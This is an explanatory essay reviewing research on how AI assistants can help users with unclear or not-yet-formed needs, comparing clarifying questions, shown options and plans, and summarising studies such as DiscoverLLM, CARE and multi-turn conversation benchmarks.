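In a study of 22 people, mostly master's students, each participant used both CARE and an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip and learn a skill. Sixteen preferred CARE. Participants rated it 4.20 out of 5 on average and the chatbot 3.25, a large difference of 1.12 standard deviations. CARE's clearest advantages were in organising the task and prompting new ideas. Fourteen people strongly agreed that it had inspired them to consider new aspects, compared with five for the chatbot. CARE's answers were not reliably more complete or better suited to the person than the chatbot's.

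Peng and colleagues distinguish hidden needs, which people know about but don't mention, from latent needs, which they don't recognise until something prompts them. One participant wanted to take up baseball, and CARE asked about the coach's style, which the participant "had never thought about before". The question helped the participant begin to form a need. But four participants found the questions excessive, and one was unsure how to answer questions about things he didn't care about. The study measured participants' opinions, not their learning, and the two can differ. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes research in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on a test than a control group.

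Co-STORM, a system from researchers at Stanford, lets users explore a topic without having to ask questions. *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (2024) describes how language models play several experts who discuss the topic and question each other, while the user watches and joins in when she likes. The photographer might follow a portrait photographer and a club organiser discussing how beginners start, then interrupt to ask what happens at a club. A mind map tracks the discussion, and she gets a report at the end. In a human evaluation, 70 per cent of participants preferred Co-STORM to a search engine, and 78 per cent preferred it to a chatbot that looks up sources. These figures also measure preference. What she learned would also depend on which experts the system picked, since a panel of camera reviewers would not discuss the Sunday group.

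When a user explores in an ordinary chat, earlier ideas scroll out of sight. *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) presents CanvasConvo, which shows the same conversation as both a chat and a map. The user can branch from any message, keeping the conversation up to that point and taking it in a new direction. The photographer could follow the phone, the camera and the group in three branches and return to any of them.

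Twenty-four experienced users of language models tried the system for five days on their own work. Nearly all found it easy to return to earlier parts of a conversation, and one reused a prompt in separate branches to compare a plan for an hour a day with one for 20 minutes. They created 79 branches, though a compulsory first task had encouraged this. Chat still accounted for 47 per cent of recorded actions and the map for 28 per cent. One person "didn't know what the branch knows", and another wanted to merge two ideas, which the system could not do. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people explored more than they would have in an ordinary chat.

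### When the user wants a result

Many people who ask "What should I get?" just want a recommendation. The photographer may have a birthday to photograph on Saturday and no wish to learn much about cameras. Several of Amin and colleagues' participants said they would use a normal chat for quick things, and Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, does not object to a quick AI answer when that is all someone needs. An assistant that insisted on teaching the photographer would be deciding what she "really" wants, which Anthropic's constitution warns against.

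Learning pays off when the user will need it again. If it takes her T minutes to learn the basics, and this saves her s minutes on each of n later decisions, then in terms of time alone it is worth it when

n × s > T

If an hour of reading saves a user ten minutes on each later decision, it saves time overall after more than six decisions. Someone taking up a hobby will easily make that many, but someone buying a present for her nephew will not. This calculation omits the chance that the user discovers she wants something else, which is the main benefit for a person with an unformed need and the hardest to measure.

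Mentioning a deadline or a budget suggests that a user wants a result, while phrases like "I'm thinking about" or "how do people start" suggest that she wants to explore. Her reaction to a first answer is probably a better sign. If she asks why, or what else there is, she is exploring. Automatic detection will make mistakes, given how far the accuracy of the classifier trained on search behaviour fell once borderline tasks were included.

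The assistant can also ask, "Would you like one suggestion now, or a quick look at what's out there first?" She can answer without knowing anything about photography or having decided what she wants from it, because the question is only about how she would like to spend the next half hour.

The assistant can also combine the two. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a hybrid in which students use AI to clarify a problem and find search terms, then use a search engine to check and revise. For the photographer, the assistant could suggest the Sunday walk and add two articles by people who started in different ways, along with the word "photowalk", which she had never heard and so could not have searched for. If she only wants something to do on Sunday, she can ignore the rest.

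## Can people answer questions about what they have not yet worked out?

Whether an assistant should ask the photographer questions or show her plans depends largely on whether she can answer. People who would rather show her something often rely on a short argument:

1. A question helps only if the user has the answer.
2. A user with an unformed need does not have the answer.
3. So a question does not help her.

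Kim and colleagues, in presenting DiscoverLLM, their method of training assistants, argue that a question can bring out a wish that a user already has but hasn't mentioned. If the user hasn't formed the wish, they write, "there is nothing to surface". In their example, a user wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which tone. The user realises what would be right only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

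By definition, the second premise is true when the assistant asks, but it may be false soon afterwards because a question can make someone think. The participant who wanted to take up baseball had no view about coaches until CARE asked about coaching style. The premise also covers only questions about the need itself, and the photographer could still answer a neutral question about her situation.

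Some questions help her more than others. "What kind of photography interests you?" leaves her to come up with the kinds. "Would you rather come home with a picture you're proud of, or have spent the morning with people?" describes two possibilities, which she can compare with how she feels about her weekends. The second question is close to a set of one-line options. The argument is therefore stronger against open questions about an unfamiliar subject than against questions that describe possibilities. Much of the disagreement between askers and showers is about how much detail people need to see before they can tell what they want.

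The first premise is also too strong. If the user replies "I've no idea", the assistant still learns that it should stop asking and show them something.

### Asking people about sweaters

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested the second premise on 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each was asked about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, or say they were unsure and request either examples or a technical explanation. All 25 made at least one such request, although 28 per cent described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. Participants went on to state a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking for examples and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation.

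The researchers borrowed a distinction from economics. People can judge "search" features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples to judge "experience" features, and they need some technical knowledge to judge "credence" features, such as whether they would prefer viscose or lyocell. For the photographer, these might be her budget, the look of a blurred background and the size of a sensor. But the 25 people in the study sorted every feature except gender differently, so an assistant can't tell from the feature alone whether a question will be enough and has to watch how the person responds.

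Saracay and colleagues did not give unsure people a minute to think and then ask them the same question again, so some of the 85 per cent might have reached a preference without any examples. Requesting help also took no effort, and people with a rough preference may have wanted to look before committing. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, however vague. Still, the results show that people often want something to look at before they answer, even about an everyday item of clothing.

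### How DiscoverLLM works

To train an assistant to help users with needs they have not yet worked out, developers have to score how much its replies help. Nobody can observe how much of a need a real person has worked out, so Kim and colleagues built a user simulator that represents a user's wishes as trees, with general wishes at the top and specific ones below.

Kim and colleagues start from a finished piece of work, such as a short story. A language model lists the specific requirements that the story meets, rewrites the list several times in more general terms, and arranges the results into trees. For example, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "the pet is indoors". The average piece has between five and six trees and about 27 requirements. The researchers had 38 online workers check 314 links between a general requirement and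 a more specific one. The two requirements concerned the same aspect of the work in 85.7 per cent of the links, and in 85.1 per cent of those the second was meaningfully more specific, so about 73 per cent of the links passed both checks.

The simulated user begins with only a few general wishes and can state only those it has discovered. If it has discovered "pet" but not "cat", it can ask for a different sort of pet but can't say which. In a halfway state, called emerging, it can hint vaguely.

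At any point, only the wishes directly below a discovered one can be unlocked. A reply unlocks such a wish by including it in a draft or explicitly asking about it. If the draft also meets a more specific wish further down the same branch, it unlocks that one too. Each related but wrong alternative earns 0.25 in partial credit towards a wish. The program draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each wish, and when the credit passes that threshold, the wish moves forward by one state.

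Suppose a simulated photographer has a tree that runs from "something for my weekends" to "outdoors with other people" to "a walking group that carries cameras", and the photographer has discovered only the first of these.

- "What would you like to do at weekends?" unlocks nothing.
- "Would you like to be outdoors with other people?" unlocks the second wish.
- A plan for joining the Sunday group unlocks the second and the third.
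- A choir and a pottery class are two near misses for the second wish, worth 0.5 together. If its threshold is 0.6, only 0.1 remains, and one more near miss on the next turn makes the wish emerge.

The assistant's reward for a reply is the number of wishes it unlocks, minus a penalty for length:

reward = newly discovered wishes − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model writes. A reply of 650 tokens that unlocks two wishes scores 2 minus a length penalty of 0.4, or 1.6, and a short question that unlocks none scores 0. The penalty is capped at 1, so even an extremely long reply scores at least 1 if it unlocks two wishes. In the last stage of training for one of the models, replies could reach 500 tokens before the penalty applied, up from 250.

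To make training examples, Kim and colleagues had two models reply at each turn of a simulated conversation: GPT-4.1, with instructions to explore with the user, and GPT-4o-mini. The reply with the higher reward served as the good example and the other as the bad one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, first to imitate the good conversations and then to prefer the better of two replies. Finally, they trained Qwen directly on the reward.

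### Results with simulated users

The three tasks were creative writing, based on stories from an online forum; technical writing, based on news articles; and drawing in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. Each task had 100 test pieces, and every conversation lasted five turns and ran three times. The baselines were the untrained models, the same models with a prompt to help users discover what they want, and, for Llama, CollabLLM, a model that asks questions.

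The first number in each cell below is the discovery score, which is the percentage of wishes that the simulated user discovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. The second is the percentage of the most specific wishes that the finished piece met, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | SVG drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 32.5 |
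| Llama, prompted | 37.7 / 26.4 | 43.6 / 33.5 | 40.0 / 30.9 |
| CollabLLM (Llama) | 37.3 / 28.0 | 45.8 / 33.7 | 43.0 / 29.9 |
| DiscoverLLM (Llama) | 42.4 / 28.4 | 49.0 / 35.9 | 51.6 / 37.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 33.7 | 47.0 / 32.0 |
| Qwen, prompted | 39.0 / 30.8 | 41.3 / 33.8 | 47.0 / 35.6 |
| DiscoverLLM (Qwen) | 45.2 / 33.7 | 48.2 / 35.5 | 48.7 / 38.6 |

DiscoverLLM had the highest discovery score in five of the six comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The exception was technical writing with Llama, where it scored 49.0 and the untrained model scored 49.1. News articles share a structure that the assistant has to get right first, and DiscoverLLM kept varying it. It still used about 11 per cent fewer tokens than the untrained model.

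Uncovering more wishes also did not always lead to better work. In creative writing with Llama, DiscoverLLM uncovered more wishes than the untrained model, but its finished stories met fewer of the specific ones. The 11.3 per cent improvement that Kim and colleagues report on that measure came from another version of the model, which was trained only to imitate good conversations and uncovered fewer wishes.

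The prompt to help users discover what they wanted had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama. It raised Qwen's discovery score in creative writing from 35.2 to 39.0 and lowered Llama's in drawing from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen responded by offering concrete options, while Llama mostly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users could not answer. Kim and colleagues attribute CollabLLM's low scores to the same problem.

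### What the simulator takes for granted

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that questions fail when people haven't worked out what they want, because the simulator's rules guarantee that some questions will fail. A language model scores each reply, and under its instructions, generic questions about broader aspects do not help the user discover a wish. A question like "What type of pet?" therefore has no chance of matching. If a reply contains several options, only one has to match, so three drafts have three chances. The only drawback of the wrong drafts is their added length, and they may even earn partial credit.

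When prompted Llama's score fell, it had asked a kind of question that the rules do not reward. If asked what type of pet they wanted, a real person might have thought for a moment and typed "a cat". We can't use the simulator to estimate how often that would happen, because Kim and colleagues designed it so that it never does.

The same rules reward questions that name possibilities. Asking "Would you like it to be about a cat?" unlocks the wish for a cat just as writing a story about a cat does. DiscoverLLM therefore provides no evidence against such questions, and an assistant could earn a high reward by asking nothing else.

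Saracay and colleagues chose a different rule for their simulated shoppers. If a shopper needs examples to judge a feature, no question can help, however specific it is. The clothes shoppers could form preferences on an average of 36.7 features, but questions could help them do so for only 6.1 of these, about a sixth. On this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the full list of preferences. After five turns of conversation, the assistant and the simulated shopper together picked the right one only 27.6 per cent of the time. The two teams' simulators make conflicting assumptions about whether naming a possibility is enough, so running either one again won't show which is right. The rule for shoppers at least has some support from the sweater study.

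Kim and colleagues checked whether their results depended on other details of the simulator. They replaced the language model behind it with two others, let it consider all its trees at once, and tripled the credit for near misses. DiscoverLLM still led by 2.8 to 4.4 points each time, but none of these tests changed the rule about generic questions.

DiscoverLLM was also tested on the simulator from the CollabLLM work, whose users know exactly what they want and can answer questions about it. This test is more informative, because DiscoverLLM might have done badly with such users. Its documents scored 0.274 for similarity to the target, compared with 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM. Training an assistant to help with unformed needs does not seem to have made it worse at helping people who already know what they want, at least in simulation.

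### The study of 75 people

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants: untrained Qwen, prompted Qwen or DiscoverLLM. Participants picked a topic from a list, exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the experience out of ten. The share who gave a rating of 8 or higher was 84 per cent for DiscoverLLM, 80 per cent for untrained Qwen and 72 per cent for prompted Qwen.

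The percentages suggest three groups of 25, in which case 84, 80 and 72 per cent are 21, 20 and 18 people, and DiscoverLLM leads the untrained model by one person. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 17 points in the untrained model's favour to 25 points in DiscoverLLM's. The 12-point lead over the prompted model could also be chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the researchers would have needed about 1,440 people in each group to distinguish 84 from 80 per cent, and about 180 to distinguish 84 from 72 per cent. Comparing average ratings is more sensitive than using a cut-off at 8, but with 25 people in each group it would reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

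The comments are more useful than the ratings. One person felt that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking", but others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised. A user of the prompted model liked options that "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", although participants also felt that this model wasted time before starting work.

Even a much larger version of this study would not have tested the second premise, because the study left out prompted Llama and CollabLLM, the assistants that mostly asked questions. Prompted Qwen, which some participants used, tends to offer options, so the study compared different ways of showing things.

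Kim and colleagues also used the conversations to check their assumption that people do not abandon a wish once they have discovered it. A language model flagged possible changes of mind, and the researchers read each flagged case. They found real reversals in 4 of the 75 conversations (5.3 per cent). In one, a user asked for fantasy and later wanted the story "grounded in reality". The model may have missed others, since the researchers checked only the cases it flagged. Reversals are probably also rarer when people write for 15 minutes for a small payment than when they take up a hobby over several months.

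### How often people can answer

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how people answer questions when they do know what they want. Each online worker was assigned a product from an Amazon category they knew, and read its description and looked at its picture before it disappeared from the screen. A program then tried to find the product by asking whether one thing after another was relevant to it, and the worker could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The program corrected any wrong answers before using them in one version, with 53 people, and used the answers as given in the other, with 48.

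| | Answers corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Not sure (%) | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Wrong (%) | 17.3 | 12.2 |
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product (%) | 77 | 38 |
| Stopped because they were tired of questions (%) | 14 | 34 |
| Found the system helpful (%) | 83.9 | 66 |

Although people had just read about the product, about 27 per cent of the answers in the first version and 22 per cent in the second were wrong or "not sure". People did not seem to notice, as 98 per cent of those in the first version called the questions easy.

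Wrong answers lose much more information than "not sure" does. Suppose the photographer has one of the three readings in mind. The question about phone pictures would provide 1 bit of information if everyone could answer it correctly. If 9.6 per cent of people are not sure, it provides about 0.90 bits. If another 17.3 per cent give the wrong answer, whichever reading they have in mind, it provides only about 0.27. An assistant should therefore make "I don't know" an easy reply, so that users who don't know are less likely to guess.

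These rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 online workers answered questions about 33 products, and 95 per cent of their answers were correct, 3.5 per cent were "not sure" and 1.5 per cent were wrong. In the first study, a few questions almost always got wrong answers, perhaps because they were ambiguous.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions people can answer when they report a software fault. People can usually answer questions about what they observed, such as "What URL appears in the error message?", but not questions about how the program works internally. The researchers trained a small model to ask answerable questions about details that matter. It asked 3.0 questions per fault, compared with GPT-5's 5.1, and helped a coding agent fix about as many faults. The users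 were simulated, and a question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer. Still, the study gives another reason to ask the photographer about her recent weekends before asking about photography.

Naming the possible answers also makes replying easier. *ProCompNav* (2026) reports tests of a system that has to find the particular object a person means. All 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones, and their median time to answer was 2.69 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds for open ones. When they answered open questions in Korean, 89.1 per cent of their replies had three words or fewer.

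All these participants had a product, a fault or an object in mind, so they had a right answer to give. Zou and colleagues say they deliberately left out exploratory use. Someone who has not yet worked out what they need would presumably be unsure more than 10 per cent of the time, but none of these studies shows how much more.

### Good and poor questions in web search

People may be better off not being asked a poor question, even if they could answer it. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that high-quality questions improved people's search results and satisfaction, while low- and middling-quality ones did harm.

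Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, studied whole search sessions in which the search engine might ask several questions. Their 89 participants completed 241 sessions on four tasks, such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", followed by five places to choose from. A middling one was whether the person needed information about Bellevue, Nebraska. A poor one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Some people saw no questions, some saw questions of only one quality, and others saw a question of some kind after every search.

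| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated helpful (%) | Correct results found | Session time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25 | 1.86 | 67 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22 | 2.17 | 69 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50 | 1.58 | 56 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72 | 2.96 | 90 |
| One every time, including good ones | 3.32 | 62 | 2.47 | 109 |

People were happiest when they saw only good questions, and poor ones left them less satisfied than no questions. Asking every time removed the gain in satisfaction, even when some of the questions were good. The harm from poor questions is not visible in the number of correct results, where no group had a statistically reliable difference from the no-question group. The good result for middling questions also conflicts with the 2023 study, so it would be unwise to rely on small differences here.

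People clicked on an answer to about a quarter of the poor questions and nearly two thirds of the good ones. A later good question partly made up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a poor question was followed by a good one, and 2.97 where it was followed by another poor one.

The good question about Bellevue names the possibilities, while the poor one assumes the wrong Bellevue and asks for details. This fits the idea that people answer best when they have something to recognise. But the instructions told participants which Bellevue they wanted, so their request was ambiguous rather than not yet worked out. Recognising a town you have just read about is much easier than recognising what you want from your weekends.

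### Answers that are not yet preferences

People nearly always answer a question that offers them options, but they may not have formed a preference. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half first answered two questions with two options each, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it. Each option had a benefit and a drawback, and neither was right or wrong. Everyone then received recommendations, and two out of three broke one of the stated requirements.

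People who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52 per cent, compared with 39 per cent). They accepted 60 per cent of the faulty recommendations when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it concerned something else.

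This may be partly because the assistant followed people's answers, so its recommendations suited them better and they had more reason to accept them. But if the photographer picks "learning the craft" only because she has to pick something, she would get a camera plan that seems to follow from her own words, and she might look less hard for reasons to doubt it. An assistant that offers her two possibilities should therefore include "neither" and "I'm not sure yet", and treat her choice as provisional.

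### An experiment that would settle the point

The sweater study needs only a few changes to test the second premise properly. Researchers could recruit people who are thinking of taking up a hobby and ask them twice, a few days apart, what they hope to get from it. Those who say they don't know, or who give a different answer the second time, have a need that is at least partly unformed. The researchers would then assign each of them at random to one of five groups:

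- a minute to think, with no question
- an open question, such as "What kind of photography interests you?"
- a question about their life, such as "What was going on when you thought of this?"
- a question that names three possibilities in a line each
- the same three possibilities as full plans

Afterwards, everyone would write down what they want. A week later, the researchers would ask again without reminding them of their answer, and offer a real choice between a guided photo walk, the loan of a camera and a lesson in using their phone. A preference would count as formed only if it lasted the week and matched what the person chose. If one method produced such a preference in 50 per cent of people and another in 65 per cent, groups of about 170 would give the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, so it would need around 850 people in total.

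If the argument against questions is right, the three groups that got a question will do no better than the group that only had a minute to think, and the group that saw full plans will do better than all of them. If the one-line possibilities work as well as the plans, an assistant can ask its question and spare people most of the reading. If a minute to think works as well as anything else, many of these people could have answered an ordinary question, given a little time.

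## Do current assistants notice an unclear request, and act on it?

An assistant must recognise that the photographer's "What should I get?" leaves something out before it can choose between asking, showing, guessing and exploring. It must then choose to act on that, ask for the right thing, and make good use of her reply. An assistant that managed each of these steps 80 per cent of the time would manage all four only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41 per cent of the time. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and models are much better at some than at others.

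### Recognising that something is missing

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared whether models recognise that a question is ambiguous with how they respond to it. It used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions and separately judged whether each was ambiguous. They ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included two versions each of Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. Another model then sorted the answers into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions.

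Most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when judging them, but almost never asked about them when answering. The Claude models asked most often, but only about 5 per cent of the time.

Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they may not have been able to tell the two apart. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of the 575 ambiguous questions and 60 per cent of the 425 clear ones. Of the roughly 658 questions it flags, 403, or 61 per cent, would be ambiguous, hardly better than the 57.5 per cent it would get by flagging questions at random. If it asked for clarification each time it flagged a question, it would also bother 255 people whose questions were clear. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, recognising about 90 per cent of the clear questions but only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

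Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 per cent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 per cent on ambiguous ones. But models asked for clarification even less often, and they became more likely to judge a question clear, apparently because the passages made it look answerable. Assistants that search the web before replying may have the same problem. A search for the photographer's message would return many buying guides, which could make the message look like an ordinary request for a camera.

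Models and people also explained ambiguity differently. The models too often attributed it to a name that several people or things share, and too rarely to an unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battle. The photographer's message has no ambiguous name either.

### Choosing to ask

Su and Cardie's prompts told the models to answer, so the models may have asked few questions partly because they were following instructions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real messages to a commercial assistant. More than half lacked critical information, and models asked for it in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases. The researchers evaluated seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and larger models were not clearly better.

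VagueBench is a test made by removing information from complete requests. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" first loses the word "summarize" and eventually becomes "Help me work on this article". After training on requests like these, a medium-sized open model drew out missing information on over 88 per cent of the vague ones, without asking too much about the complete ones. Models can therefore learn to ask much more often than they do by default.

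This is probably the best available guide to the assistants people use, although all three companies have since released newer models. It also agrees with Google's health study, in which the ordinary assistant rarely began with a question. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how an assistant should treat an unclear request, but don't report how often the companies' products ask about one. GPT-5.4 Thinking can also show its plan at the start, so users can correct it without being asked a question.

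In some tests, models more often ask for clarification or refuse to answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models answered 98.3 per cent of fully specified factual prompts. When the prompts were underspecified, they answered 31.8 per cent correctly and 34.5 per cent incorrectly, and asked for clarification or refused on the rest, about a third. But 52 per cent of their answers to underspecified prompts were wrong, compared with 39 per cent for fully specified ones, so they did not reliably abstain when they were going to be wrong.

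A model can also notice a gap in a request without asking about it. If it replies, "Assuming you mean the 1982 film", it has told the user about the ambiguity, but under Su and Cardie's categories this would presumably count as a direct answer. OpenAI often recommends such a reply over a question in its guidance. A low rate of questions is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than a low combined rate of questions and stated assumptions.

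### Asking for the right thing

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, created problems in which they knew exactly how much information was missing. They call this amount k, the smallest number of facts that together always settle the answer. Suppose an assistant has three plans for the photographer and these rules for choosing between them:

- If she wants company, suggest the Sunday group.
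- If she doesn't want company but would buy a camera, suggest the camera plan.
- If she wants neither, suggest the phone exercises.

The assistant doesn't know whether she wants company or whether she would buy a camera. Both answers together always settle the choice, but one alone may not, so k = 2. If she says yes to company, one question is enough. With the probabilities used before, asking about company first takes an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 questions. Asking about the camera first always takes two, because the assistant would still need to know whether she wants company.

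Now suppose the assistant asks about company and, if the answer is "no", suggests the phone exercises without asking about a camera. It would choose the right plan in 20 + 50 = 70 per cent of cases, but would have enough information to be sure in only 20 per cent. Huang and colleagues therefore measure how often a model gathers enough information, as well as how often it answers correctly. They also test each problem with every possible hidden answer, so a model can't succeed by always guessing the most likely one.

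Their collection has 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, gene networks, medicine and games of Twenty Questions. In the logic problems, the model gets rules and some facts about a person called Alice, and must work out whether another statement about her is true. Models nearly always detected that something was missing, treating only 0.6 per cent of the incomplete problems as complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right pair of facts more than 40 per cent of the time, and telling models how many to pick helped only modestly.

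Models did better when they could ask about one fact at a time and see each answer before choosing the next question. These are the results for some of the models on the logic problems:

| Model | Gathered enough, k = 2 (%) | Answered correctly, k = 2 (%) | Kept asking after it had enough, k = 2 (%) | Gathered enough, k = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 78.5 | 95.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 94.0 | 97.5 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
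| Qwen3.5-122B | 84.3 | 92.5 | 68.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0 | 80.8 | 43.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3 | 80.8 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.0 | 74.3 | 42.0 | 27.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped asking questions too early, while GPT-5 usually asked more than it needed to. Gemini's accuracy looks respectable mainly because the statement about Alice is either true or false, so a random guess is right half the time. If Gemini guessed at random whenever it lacked information, it would be right 61.0 + 39.0 / 2 = 80.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly its actual score.

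The ranking of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed on one set of gene-network problems. With four facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information 90.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5 62.8 per cent. A model that gathers enough information before stopping in one subject may therefore not do so in another.

A poor first question did little harm in the logic problems if the next one was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually gathering enough information differed by no more than five percentage points depending on whether the first useful question came first or second. Order mattered more in the medical problems. For example, the examination that should come next for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually got every necessary fact.

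The logic and gene-network prompts told the models that they had too little information and must ask questions. These problems therefore test what models ask and when they stop asking, not whether they would ask without being told to.

### Using the reply

Asking a good question doesn't help if the assistant can't use the answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on example conversations about financial reports. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, Llama did so for about 68 per cent of ambiguous questions and Qwen for about 71 per cent, and both were only slightly worse than before at recognising when to answer directly.

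After asking, though, Llama answered correctly only 28 per cent of the time and Qwen 18 per cent. Llama therefore asked and then answered correctly on only 19 per cent (0.68 × 0.28) of the ambiguous questions, and Qwen on 13 per cent. Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining difficulty is understanding and using the reply. But some of the failures must have come from asking the wrong thing, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" to any question that did not match the expected one. The financial questions also often required calculations, which small models may get wrong even with all the information.

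Games of Twenty Questions provide better evidence. Huang and colleagues gave different models the same completed questions and answers and asked each to name the hidden object. Stronger models named it correctly more often, so some failures come from poor use of the answers.

### Goals that the user left out

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, studied users who leave out some of their goals because they misunderstand what the assistant knows or can do. In their example, someone asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, and the user has to pay overdraft fees.

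To test this, the researchers used planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model saw some of the simulated user's goals and the plan the user expected it to follow, and had to name all the goals. None of the models asked a question on its own, but the prompts asked directly for the list of goals. The researchers then had the models write questions, which another model answered in the user's place. The table shows how often two of the models named every goal without adding any wrong ones.

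| Puzzle | Gemma 4, no questions (%) | Gemma 4, after asking (%) | Qwen3.5, no questions (%) | Qwen3.5, after asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Serving snacks | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Delivering packages | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Directing rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Directing satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking helped Gemma greatly on the blocks puzzle but made Qwen worse at four of the five puzzles. After asking, both models were more likely to add goals that the user did not have. Gemma did this in 33 per cent of its answers, up from 17, and Qwen in 36 per cent, up from 11. This was partly because the simulated user sometimes gave false information. At other times it listed every goal, which left the model little to work out.

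Real users can also give misleading answers, and an assistant might read too much into them. If the photographer mentions her nephew in passing, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she wants a course in photographing children.

### When the details arrive over several messages

Users often add details as a conversation goes on, whether or not the assistant asks for them. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested how well 15 models cope with this. The researchers took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, and split them into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message.

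Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0. The rewording was not the main problem, because models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message. When the pieces came separately, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but their results became much less consistent, with good and bad runs on the same instruction differing by about 50 points on average.

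Newer models seem to do a little better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested more recent models and found a drop of 33 per cent, with some losing only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss varied by task and model, and models that did better with the whole instruction did not necessarily hold up better when the details came gradually. Looking up documents does not remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but still lost an average of 5.4 points out of 100, even with retrieved documents to work from.

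Laban and colleagues found that models often attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that answer after the user adds more information. This weakens the case for giving a committed answer, which depends on the user being able to correct it. If the photographer says she wants to meet people, the assistant might add a paragraph about clubs to its phone exercises when it should start again.

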